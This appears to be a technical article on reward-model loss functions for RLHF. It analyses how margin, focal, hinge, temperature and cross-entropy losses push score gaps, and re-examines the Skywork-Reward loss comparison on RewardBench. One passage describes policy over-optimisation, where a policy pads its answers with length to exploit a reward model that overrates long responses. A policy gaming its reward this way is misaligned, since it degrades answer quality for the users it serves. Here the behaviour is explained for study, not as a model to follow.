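# Score margins and over-confidence in reward models: does widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses help or hurt?

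## How a reward model learns scores from preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants use these scores in a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scores are also useful without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a system writes N answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

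There is no direct way to measure the quality of an essay or a piece of advice. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people find it far easier to compare two responses than to score each one consistently. Annotators, or language models standing in for them, therefore usually read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. This produces a preference pair, which consists of a chosen response and a rejected response, with no scores attached.

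The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard way to build a reward model. Developers take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that outputs one number, the score. The layer's input is the hidden state, the vector that the network computes for the response, usually at the last token. Training then adjusts the whole network until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

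### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks one item over another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

A network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score. Let a be the score of the chosen response, b the score of the rejected one, and g = a − b the score gap. Then

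P(chosen preferred) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) = σ(g)

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In the example the scores are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 1 = 0, the gap is 1.10, and σ(1.10) is again 75%.

Training looks for the network weights under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of that probability and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the Bradley-Terry loss. For one pair it is

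L(g) = −log σ(g) = log(1 + exp(−g))

The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), so the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap comes out very simply:

dL/dg = −(1 − σ(g))

The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap g is the probability the model still assigns to the rejected response being the preferred one. Since g = a − b, where a is the chosen response's score and b is the rejected response's score, the loss pushes a up and b down equally strongly.

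| Score gap | P(chosen preferred) | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | −0.953 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | −0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | −0.047 |

The gradient is largest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Raising the gap from −3 to −1 lowers the loss by 1.74, while raising it from 1 to 3 lowers the loss by 0.26. But the gradient never reaches zero or changes sign, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, even on a pair that the model already ranks correctly. At a gap of 10, the gradient is still about −0.00005.

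### Shifting and stretching the scores

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss also stay the same. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward models can agree on every comparison even if one gives mostly positive scores and the other mostly negative ones.

Doubling every score makes the model's predictions more confident without adding any information about which response is better. The order of the responses stays the same, but a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 73% to 88%.

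Whether stretching the scores this way lowers the loss depends on the model's mistakes. Suppose a model ranks three out of four pairs correctly, and every gap is either +1 or −1. Doubling the scores cuts the loss on each correct pair from 0.31 to 0.13 but raises it on each wrong pair from 1.31 to 2.13, so the average rises from 0.56 to 0.63. The average loss is lowest when the gap is log 3 ≈ 1.10, where the model's stated probability of 75% matches the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Wrongly ranked pairs limit how large the scores get, so if the training set leaves the model with none (one-sided data), the scores can grow without limit.

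Pukdee and colleagues prove that if real preferences follow the Bradley-Terry form and the network can represent them, the scores that minimise the expected loss reproduce the true preference probabilities. This guarantee does not hold with finite data and a very large network.

### Four quantities called "margin"

Much of the confusion about wide gaps arises because researchers use "margin" for four different numbers. One imaginary pair of responses can illustrate all four. An annotator rated the chosen response 5 out of 5 and the rejected one 2. The reward model scores them 2.1 and 0.6. If many people compared the two, 90% would prefer the chosen one.

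The score gap is the model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, here 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5. Pukdee and colleagues call this the pairwise margin. It changes at every training step.

A required margin is a number, m, that the designer writes into the loss. The plain Bradley-Terry loss has no m. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested alternatives that include the hinge loss, max(0, m − g), which is positive until the gap g reaches m and zero after that. The imaginary pair therefore still contributes to training when m = 2, but not when m = 1.

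Preference strength is how much better the annotator thought the chosen response was. In Lambert's example, as here, it is 5 − 2 = 3. Most training sets keep only which response won, but a designer can include the strength in the loss as a required margin that varies by pair. Three points on a rating scale may not correspond to three units of score.

The true gap is the difference in quality that the model estimates. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 90% preference corresponds to a gap of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, so the model's 1.5 is an underestimate. The ranking is still correct because, as Pukdee and colleagues show, an estimated gap has the right sign as long as its error is smaller than the true gap. An error of 0.7 does not affect the ranking when the true gap is 2.2, but it can reverse a pair whose true gap is 0.2. Pairs with large true gaps are therefore easier to rank, but a loss that stretches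 the model's outputs does not change the true gaps.

### Accuracy, calibration, over-confidence and over-optimisation

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. A model with score gaps of 0.1, 0.4, 6 and −0.2 on four test pairs has an accuracy of 75%. Multiplying the gaps by ten would not change the accuracy, because only their signs count.

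A reward model is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among pairs where it gives the higher-scoring response an 80% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, people should prefer that response about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated model is less confident when people often disagree. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that annotators disagree so often in some older preference test sets that accuracy there tops out between 60% and 70%. A calibrated model's confidence on those sets should average no more than that.

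A model is over-confident when it predicts preferences with higher probability than the rate at which it is right. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) measures this as mean confidence minus accuracy, so a model that is 95% sure on average and right on 80 pairs out of 100 is over-confident by 0.15. The paper mainly studies CLM, a model that picks between answers by comparing their vector representations. On one benchmark, CLM was right on only 54.9% of pairs, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.235. Rescaling with a single constant, fitted on separate examples, cut the calibration error there from 0.235 to 0.032 without changing any ranking. CLM is a much weaker judge than a good reward model, so we can infer little about reward models from the size of its error. But the same arithmetic applies to them, so one can correct this kind of over-confidence after training, or make it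 worse, without changing how well the model ranks responses.

Over-optimisation occurs when further gains on the training signal no longer improve real quality, or start to reduce it. It can happen to the reward model or to the policy. A reward model is over-optimised if, for example, a second pass over the training pairs lowers the training loss but accuracy on fresh pairs drops from 82% to 79%. Developers commonly make only one pass to avoid this, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass sometimes helps. Eight of the eighteen best reward models in their comparison were trained for two passes. According to Lambert, the policy becomes over-optimised because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates long answers. As training continues, the policy's average score climbs from 2 to 6, while human readers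 like its answers more at first, then less as the answers fill up with padding.

### RewardBench and what came after it

Most of the early evidence on reward-model losses comes from RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024 as the first general benchmark for reward models. Its core has 2,985 pairs in four sections.

| Section | Pairs | What the pairs contain |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Stronger and weaker answers to open-ended requests |
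| Chat Hard | 456 | Trick questions and polished answers that miss the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Requests to refuse, and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 984 pairs of correct and buggy code, 447 of right and wrong mathematics |

A reward model wins a pair if it scores the chosen response higher. A section's score is the percentage of pairs the model wins, with the mathematics pairs weighted up to count as much as the code pairs. The original overall score also included a fifth section at half weight, made up of about 17,200 pairs from older test sets. Later papers often average only the four core sections, which can change the overall score. ArmoRM, for example, scores 89.0 with the fifth section and 90.8 without it.

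RewardBench scoring uses only the sign of each gap, so a loss that widens gaps improves a model's result only if it also corrects some wrong rankings. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores behind the rankings and found that the distributions differed widely between models. They left for future work the question of which shape is best for training a policy.

RewardBench scores are now close to the maximum. The highest score in the RewardBench paper's results table is ArmoRM's 89.0, while the best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached 97.8. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturation but still uses it because it is widely used. More seriously, *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently bring better results on newer tests. *How to Evaluate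 Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

A reward model can score well on RewardBench and still often prefer a wrong answer with a more impressive style. The first-generation model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 94.3 on RewardBench but only 42.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench, a 2024 test that separates substance from style. The wrong answer has the more impressive style in that part, and random guessing would score 50%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 42.4%, for a smaller Gemma model trained on the same preference data.

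RewardBench 2, the direct successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Each prompt usually comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Across 113 reward models, scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-16 sampling, but they predicted results after reinforcement learning much less well.

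One of the six domains, Ties, tests the size of score gaps as well as their sign. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Even this test compares gaps only with one another, so multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the result. None of these benchmarks would detect over-confidence that comes purely from the scale of the scores.

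By 2026 researchers commonly report RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench together with JudgeBench, as *Skill-RM* (2026) does. JudgeBench tests objective judgment on difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In October 2026 Nandakishore measured an 8-billion-parameter second-generation Skywork model at 97.6% on RewardBench, 92.3% on RM-Bench, 87.6% on RewardBench 2 without Ties, and 76.4% on JudgeBench, so scores on RM-Bench are also nearing the maximum. Specialised offshoots include *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), for mixed text and images, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), for long research reports.

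Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that losses designed to widen the score gap did not improve overall performance on the original RewardBench and in some cases reduced it. They left the reason to future research. The standard Bradley-Terry loss already encourages wider gaps, since it falls whenever the gap in a correctly ranked pair grows, so it is unclear why a loss that encourages even wider gaps would help or hurt.

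## How each alternative loss acts on a pair

The alternative losses differ from the Bradley-Terry loss in how strongly they push different pairs apart and whether they ever stop pushing. Liu and colleagues, the Skywork-Reward team, tried seven alternatives and described each as designed to increase or maximise the gap. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the Bradley-Terry loss with two more alternatives, which use preference strength.

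Training changes scores only through the gradient, so this section describes each loss by its push, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap g. A positive push widens the gap and a negative push narrows it. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the push is 1 − σ(g).

We compare the losses on the same four imaginary pairs, with gaps of 5 (very well ranked), 3 (well ranked), 0.2 (nearly tied) and −3 (misranked). The Bradley-Terry pushes on them are 0.007, 0.047, 0.450 and 0.953, in that order, so the misranked pair is pushed about 20 times as hard as the pair with a gap of 3.

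Ratios like this matter more than absolute sizes because Liu and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. Multiplying the whole loss by ten therefore changes little, but changing how much weight each pair gets relative to the others changes what the network learns.

### A required margin inside the sigmoid

The simplest change subtracts a required margin m from the gap before applying the sigmoid:

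L = −log σ(g − m), push = 1 − σ(g − m)

Adding a margin m moves the Bradley-Terry loss curve m units to the right. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the gradient is at least one half until the gap reaches m, and then shrinks. It never reaches zero, so the loss keeps widening gaps that already exceed the margin.

With m = 3, the pushes on the four pairs are 0.119, 0.500, 0.943 and 0.998. The push on the well-ranked pair rises more than tenfold, from 0.047 to 0.5. The push on the misranked pair was already close to the maximum of 1, so it rises only 5%. It is now about twice the push on the well-ranked pair, down from 20 times. On pairs far beyond the margin, a required margin of 3 has almost the same effect as multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss by e³, or about 20, but it has almost no effect on badly misranked pairs.

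A fixed margin moves training effort towards the easy pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a common argument for margins. Li and colleagues write that the margin makes the model concentrate on harder pairs, because pairs below the margin get a stronger push than pairs above it. Those pairs do get a stronger push, but the standard loss also pushes harder on difficult pairs, with a much sharper contrast between hard and easy ones.

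Their own method avoids much of this problem by setting the margin separately for each pair. The margin is larger when the two responses have similar hidden states and the model scores them almost equally, and smaller when the gap is already wide. If the well-ranked pair gets a margin of 0.5 and the misranked pair gets 1, the pushes are 0.076 and 0.982. Their ratio is 13 to 1, much closer to the standard loss's ratio.

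### The same number as a weight

Wang and colleagues also moved m outside the logarithm, in a loss they call Scaled Bradley-Terry:

L = −m log σ(g), push = m(1 − σ(g))

Here m is the rating their annotators gave each preference: slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). With m = 3, the four pushes become 0.020, 0.142, 1.350 and 2.858. Each is three times the Bradley-Terry push, so the ratio between the misranked and the well-ranked pair stays at 20 to 1. Only the balance between strong and slight preferences changes. Wang and colleagues compare this weighting to sampling the strong pairs more often, and point out that the loss is not based on the assumption that the gap should be at least m.

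To explain the difference, they calculated the loss for eight combinations of gap and preference strength. The two right-hand columns add the pushes, which follow from the formulas.

| Gap | Strength | Bradley-Terry loss | Loss with m as margin | Loss with m as weight | Push, margin | Push, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
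| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

Wang and colleagues discuss a pair with a gap of 1 and a strength of 3. The model ranks it correctly, but the margin version gives it a loss of 2.13, and they warn that such a high loss could lead the model to optimise away from a correct prediction. The loss does not do this to the pair directly, because both versions push its gap wider. The pushes are nearly equal, 0.88 for the margin version and 0.81 for the other, although the margin version's loss is more than twice as large. Any harm would have to come indirectly, through network weights shared with other pairs.

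Their point about serious mistakes is better supported. The two losses have similar averages over the eight cases (2.48 and 2.36), but the weighted one concentrates its push on strong preferences that the model gets badly wrong.

They also expect the weighted version to tolerate annotation errors better, since annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones. The pushes at a gap of −3 also support this. When m is a weight, a slight preference gets a third of the push that a strong one gets. When m is a margin, the slight preference gets 0.98 and the strong one 1.00, so a mislabelled slight preference pushes the network almost as hard as a correctly labelled strong one.

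Losses with similar names can act differently on a pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines a "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" in which m is a weight outside the logarithm. The weight is 1 for two responses of the same quality level, 3 for neighbouring levels and 10 for a good response paired with a bad one. For a pair with a gap of 3, a weight of 10 gives a push of 0.47, while a required margin of 10 would give 0.999. A result for a loss with a weight is therefore not evidence about a loss with a required margin, even if both papers call it a margin loss.

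Preference strength can also go into the label. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. The training label is then 0.75 instead of 1, and the push becomes 0.75 − σ(g), which is zero at a gap of 1.10 and negative above it. The same annotation can therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on where it enters the formula. If the model scores a "slightly better" response 3 points above the other, a required margin of 1 and a weight of 1 both widen the gap, with pushes of 0.12 and 0.05, while the soft label narrows it with a push of −0.20.

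### Hinge loss and margin mean squared error

The hinge loss, max(0, m − g), has a push of 1 until the gap g reaches m and 0 after that. With m = 3, the pushes on the four pairs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the nearly tied pair gets the same push as the misranked one.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, but it starts by treating reward modelling as classification, with the loss as a function of the gap. When a model can rank the data perfectly, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss (called the logistic loss in the paper) pushes the gaps towards infinity. Minimising the hinge loss, the loss most closely tied to the idea of a margin, finds the boundary that separates chosen from rejected responses most widely. This limits the gaps, because enlarging the scores after that doesn't reduce the loss.

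Margin mean squared error goes further:

L = (g − m)², push = 2(m − g)

The pushes are now −4, 0, 5.6 and 12. This loss sets an exact target for the gap, although Liu and colleagues describe it as making the chosen response's score exceed the rejected one's by a specified margin. It penalises a gap that is too wide as heavily as one that is too narrow by the same amount. With m = 3, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 6 has a loss of 9, the same as a pair with two equal scores.

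An exact target can also be impossible to meet for every pair when a prompt has more than two responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, and the target gap for every pair is 3. If A scores 3 above B and B scores 3 above C, then A scores 6 above C, which misses the target. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a general test for such conflicts: gaps that come from a single set of scores must add up to zero around any cycle. Here the targets add up to 3 + 3 − 3 = 3, so no scores can meet them all. The squared error is smallest when the gaps are 2, 2 and 4. Hinge loss avoids this conflict because gaps of 3, 3 and 6 bring it to zero.

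In both losses, m mostly sets the scale of the scores. If you triple m and every score, the hinge loss triples and the squared error grows ninefold, but the relative weight of the pairs stays the same. A larger m therefore does not require cleaner separation, although it can still affect training through the starting scores and the learning rate. Placing m inside the sigmoid does change the relative weight of the pairs, because the sigmoid has a fixed scale.

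### Two focal losses and a misprint

Focal loss comes from object detection in images, where it keeps the many easy background examples from drowning out the difficult ones. Writing p for σ(g), the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference, the version that Liu and colleagues tested is

L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

push = (1 − p)^γ × [(1 − p) − γ p log p]

The extra factor is small when the model is confident and correct, and a larger γ makes it shrink faster. With γ = 2, the four pushes are 0.0000009, 0.0003, 0.225 and 1.127. At a gap of 3, the push is about 150 times weaker than under Bradley-Terry and about 3,600 times weaker than the push on the misranked pair. A required margin inside the sigmoid has the opposite effect. Focal loss still favours wider gaps, but it almost stops widening them once a pair is safely in order.

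The second version, focal loss with penalty, comes from the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open language models. Its formula is

L = −(1 − 2 max(0, p − ½))^γ log p, with p = σ(a − b)

where a is the chosen response's score and b the rejected one's. In the Skywork-Reward paper, this formula contains a misprint. Both scores carry the subscript of the chosen response, so the gap is a − a = 0 for every pair. Taken literally, p would always be one half, the loss would always be log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the gradient would be zero. A network could not learn anything from it. The model that Liu and colleagues trained with this loss ranked well over 90% of RewardBench pairs correctly, so the error must be in the printed formula and not in their code.

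In the corrected formula, the factor in front equals 1 when the model ranks a pair wrongly, so the loss is plain Bradley-Terry. When the model ranks the pair correctly, the factor is (2(1 − p))^γ, which with γ = 2 makes the loss four times the ordinary focal loss. The pushes on the four pairs are 0.000004, 0.001, 0.898 and 0.953.

At a tie the push jumps from 0.50 to 1.19, so a pair the model has only just ranked correctly gets a harder push than any misranked pair. This partly supports Liu and colleagues' description of the loss as discouraging predictions close to a tie. The InternLM2 report gives another purpose, preventing overfitting on a large number of easy pairs, and the tiny pushes at gaps of 3 and 5 are consistent with that purpose too.

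What the InternLM2 developers call a penalty is a separate term that the Skywork formula leaves out. For a score x, it is

−(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x))

which rises without limit as the score approaches 5 or −5. They added it, with a weight of 0.02, to keep scores in the same range from one reward model to the next, so that they would not have to retune the reinforcement learning stage. If the term applies to both scores and these lie equally far above and below zero, its inward pull overtakes the push of the focal term at a gap of about 2.8. The full InternLM2 loss therefore holds gaps down even on pairs that every annotator would rank the same way.

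### Cross-entropy on single scores

All the losses so far depend only on the gap. Pointwise cross-entropy instead treats each response as a separate yes-or-no question, namely whether it was the chosen one:

L = −log σ(a) − log(1 − σ(b))

The push on the chosen score is 1 − σ(a), upwards, and the push on the rejected score is σ(b), downwards. Neither depends on the other score. The loss compares each one with zero, whatever the prompt, and so the same gap can produce very different pushes:

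| Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Loss | Push up on chosen | Push down on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.018 | 0.731 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| −1 | −4 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.731 | 0.018 |

Under Bradley-Terry, all three pairs have a loss of 0.05 and a push of 0.047 on each score. Under cross-entropy, the first and last pairs have losses nearly as high as the 1.39 of a pair with both scores at zero, even though the model ranks both correctly by a wide gap.

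This becomes a problem when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose two proofs of a hard theorem are both poor, and two pancake recipes are both good. Cross-entropy pushes the score of the better proof above zero and the score of the worse recipe below it, so it trains the network to score a bad proof higher than a good recipe. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't impose this ordering. But cross-entropy does fix the zero point, which Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined, so a score of 0 means that a response is as likely to be chosen as rejected.

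*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a theoretical defence of classification without a pairwise loss. It argues that a reward model mainly needs to put responses in the right order, and that a simple classifier can do this even if its probabilities are not calibrated. But part of the gradient of pointwise cross-entropy moves both scores in a pair up or down together relative to zero, which does not affect the order within the pair.

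When the two scores are equally far above and below zero, the cross-entropy loss simplifies to 2 log(1 + exp(−g/2)). This is twice the Bradley-Terry loss for a gap half as large, so for these centred pairs cross-entropy is the Bradley-Terry loss with a temperature of 2. The pushes on the four pairs are 0.076, 0.182, 0.475 and 0.818.

### Temperature and tempered log

A temperature T divides the gap before the sigmoid:

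L = −log σ(g/T), push = (1 − σ(g/T))/T

With T = 2, the four pushes are 0.038, 0.091, 0.238 and 0.409. The push on the misranked pair is now only 4.5 times the push on the pair with a gap of 3. But a network can undo this change by doubling all its scores. Gaps of 10, 6, 0.4 and −6 at T = 2 give the same losses and the same balance between pairs as gaps of 5, 3, 0.2 and −3 without a temperature.

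Gaikwad makes the same distinction. A method can be reduced to a standard form if it scales all pairs for a prompt equally, but not if the scaling depends on the particular pair. By that criterion, temperature only rescales the scores, whereas weighting pairs by preference strength changes the objective. During a short training run the equivalence is only approximate, because the network needs time to double its scores. Until it does, the easy pairs keep more influence than they would under the standard loss.

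Tempered log has a similar name but a very different effect. It replaces the logarithm with a power of the probability:

L = (1 − p^(1−t))/(1 − t), push = p^(1−t) × (1 − p)

As t approaches 1, this becomes the Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues set t to a negative value, which makes the curve that replaces the logarithm bend upwards instead of downwards. With t = −1, the pushes are 0.007, 0.043, 0.136 and 0.002. The well-ranked pair outweighs the misranked one by 20 to 1, the exact reverse of the ratio under the standard loss. The push is greatest at a gap of about 0.7, so training concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a small margin and puts very little weight on the pairs it misranks most badly.

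If those apparent mistakes are really labelling errors, barely correcting them is an advantage. Tang and colleagues mention the related Savage loss, which has proved robust to outliers. Like the tempered log, it cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however badly the model misranks a pair. The drawback is that training barely changes the score gap when the model really has misranked a pair.

### Where the gap settles when people disagree

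So far each pair has had one label, but annotators often disagree, and then some labels widen the gap while others narrow it. If three out of four annotators prefer the same response, each loss has a gap at which these opposing pushes balance. The table's last column gives that gap, which is positive when the majority's choice scores higher. The other columns show the pushes on the four single-label pairs.

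| Loss | Push at 5 | Push at 3 | Push at 0.2 | Push at −3 | Gap with a 75% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.450 | 0.953 | 1.10 |
| Required margin inside sigmoid, m = 3 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.943 | 0.998 | 3.70 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, m = 3 | 0.020 | 0.142 | 1.350 | 2.858 | 1.10 |
| Hinge, m = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Margin mean squared error, m = 3 | −4 | 0 | 5.6 | 12 | 1.50 |
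| Focal, γ = 2 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.225 | 1.127 | 0.41 |
| Focal with penalty, γ = 2, no barrier | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.94 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy, centred scores | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.475 | 0.818 | 2.20 |
| Tempered log, t = −1 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.136 | 0.002 | No limit |
| Temperature, T = 2 | 0.038 | 0.091 | 0.238 | 0.409 | 2.20 |

If 75% of labels favor one response in a pair, Bradley-Terry trains the score gap toward log 3 ≈ 1.10, which the sigmoid converts back to 75%. Scaled Bradley-Terry gives the same gap if dissenting labels carry the same weight as majority labels. A temperature of 2 doubles the gap, but dividing it by 2 before applying the sigmoid still gives 75%.

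Besides stretching the scale, the required margin makes the reward model over-confident. Under the ordinary sigmoid, its gap of 3.70 corresponds to a probability of 97.6%, although only 75% of people agree. More data would not correct this, because the loss is lowest at 3.70. Focal loss errs in the other direction, with a gap of 0.41 that corresponds to 60%.

With a margin of m = 3, hinge loss drives the gap to 3 for any majority short of unanimity, whether 55% or 95% of people agree. The gap therefore shows which response most people prefer, but not how many prefer it. With margin mean squared error, the gap grows linearly with the size of the majority, from 1.5 at 75% to 2.4 at 90% and 3 at unanimity.

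Tempered log is the only loss here that widens the gap without limit despite the disagreement. At a gap of 3, the majority's labels widen it with an average push of 0.032, and the dissenting labels narrow it with an average push of only 0.0005. Under Bradley-Terry, the dissenting labels would have the larger push, 0.238 against 0.036. But if the model starts out scoring the majority's choice more than 1.10 below the alternative, the minority's labels push harder under tempered log, and the loss widens the gap in the wrong direction.

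"Margin-maximising" therefore describes the intent of Liu and colleagues better than the effect of their losses. The two focal losses weaken the push to widen the gap on easy pairs, hinge loss stops pushing once the gap reaches the margin, margin mean squared error pushes the gap back down once it exceeds the margin, and temperature mostly rescales the scores. They tested seven losses, but not the one that most directly strengthens the push on pairs the model already ranks well, which puts a required margin inside the sigmoid.

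## The Skywork-Reward comparison of loss functions

The question of whether wider gaps help came from an experiment that Liu and colleagues reported in October 2024. They trained reward models from Gemma-2-27B, an open Google language model with 27 billion parameters, using either the Bradley-Terry loss or one of the seven alternatives. They scored each model on the four core sections of RewardBench.

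The training set had about 82,000 pairs. Nearly three quarters came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models write both the prompts and the responses. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, had scored five responses to each Magpie prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The remaining pairs came from *HelpSteer2* (2024), a small set with human ratings; OffsetBias, where the rejected answers look polished but contain specific errors; and WildGuardMix, which covers harmful and harmless requests. Training made two passes over the data in batches of 128 pairs, or about 1,280 weight updates.

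| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
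| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that the Bradley-Terry loss "consistently outperforms" the alternatives. Later they make the weaker claim that no alternative consistently beat it, and they leave the reasons to future research. The table supports only the weaker claim. Bradley-Terry has the best average, but it does not come first in any of the four sections and is seventh out of eight in Reasoning.

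### Where the alternatives lost points

Most of the drop from Bradley-Terry is in Chat. Cross-entropy scores 20.9 points lower than Bradley-Terry in that category, which accounts for 5.2 of the 6.2 points it loses on average. Margin mean squared error loses 5.6 points in Chat. Both score higher than Bradley-Terry in Safety, and margin mean squared error has the highest Reasoning score of all the loss functions. Tempered log is the exception, since it has the best Chat score and loses its points in Chat Hard.

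Bradley-Terry, the standard loss, ranks first overall only because of Chat, the smallest of the benchmark's four sections. Over the other three, temperature averages 93.6, focal loss 93.4, focal loss with penalty 93.3 and Bradley-Terry 93.2. The overall average weights all four sections equally, so with the section sizes that Lambert and colleagues list, one Chat pair moves it by 0.07 points, over five times as much as one code pair. Bradley-Terry's overall lead over temperature is 0.075 points before rounding, or about one Chat pair.

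The next table converts the section scores into pairs won or lost relative to Bradley-Terry. The counts are approximate because the published scores are rounded, and the Reasoning column assumes equal changes in mathematics and code.

| Loss | Chat (358) | Chat Hard (456) | Safety (740) | Reasoning (1,431) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −5 | +1 | +5 | +3 |
| Focal | −5 | +2 | 0 | +6 |
| Focal with penalty | −7 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
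| Hinge | −6 | −5 | +4 | +3 |
| Tempered log | +2 | −18 | −1 | +1 |
| Margin mean squared error | −20 | −11 | +10 | +9 |
| Cross-entropy | −75 | −19 | +15 | −23 |

If every pair counted equally, the temperature and focal models would be a few pairs ahead of the standard one, out of 2,985.

Differences this small could easily come from the choice of test pairs. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of similar pairs. For a score p on n pairs it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the Bradley-Terry model's 95.8 in Chat has a standard error of √(0.958 × 0.042/358), or 1.1 points. The standard error is 1.3 points for Chat Hard, 1.0 for Safety, 0.6 for Reasoning and 0.5 for the average.

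If two models were tested on separate sets of pairs, the difference between their average scores would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. These models were tested on the same pairs and probably share many mistakes, so the true standard error is likely to be smaller. Its size depends on how many pairs the two models rank differently, which Liu and colleagues do not report. If we use 0.7 points, temperature, hinge and both focal losses are within one standard error of Bradley-Terry. Tempered log is 1.2 standard errors below it, margin mean squared error 1.9 and cross-entropy almost 7.

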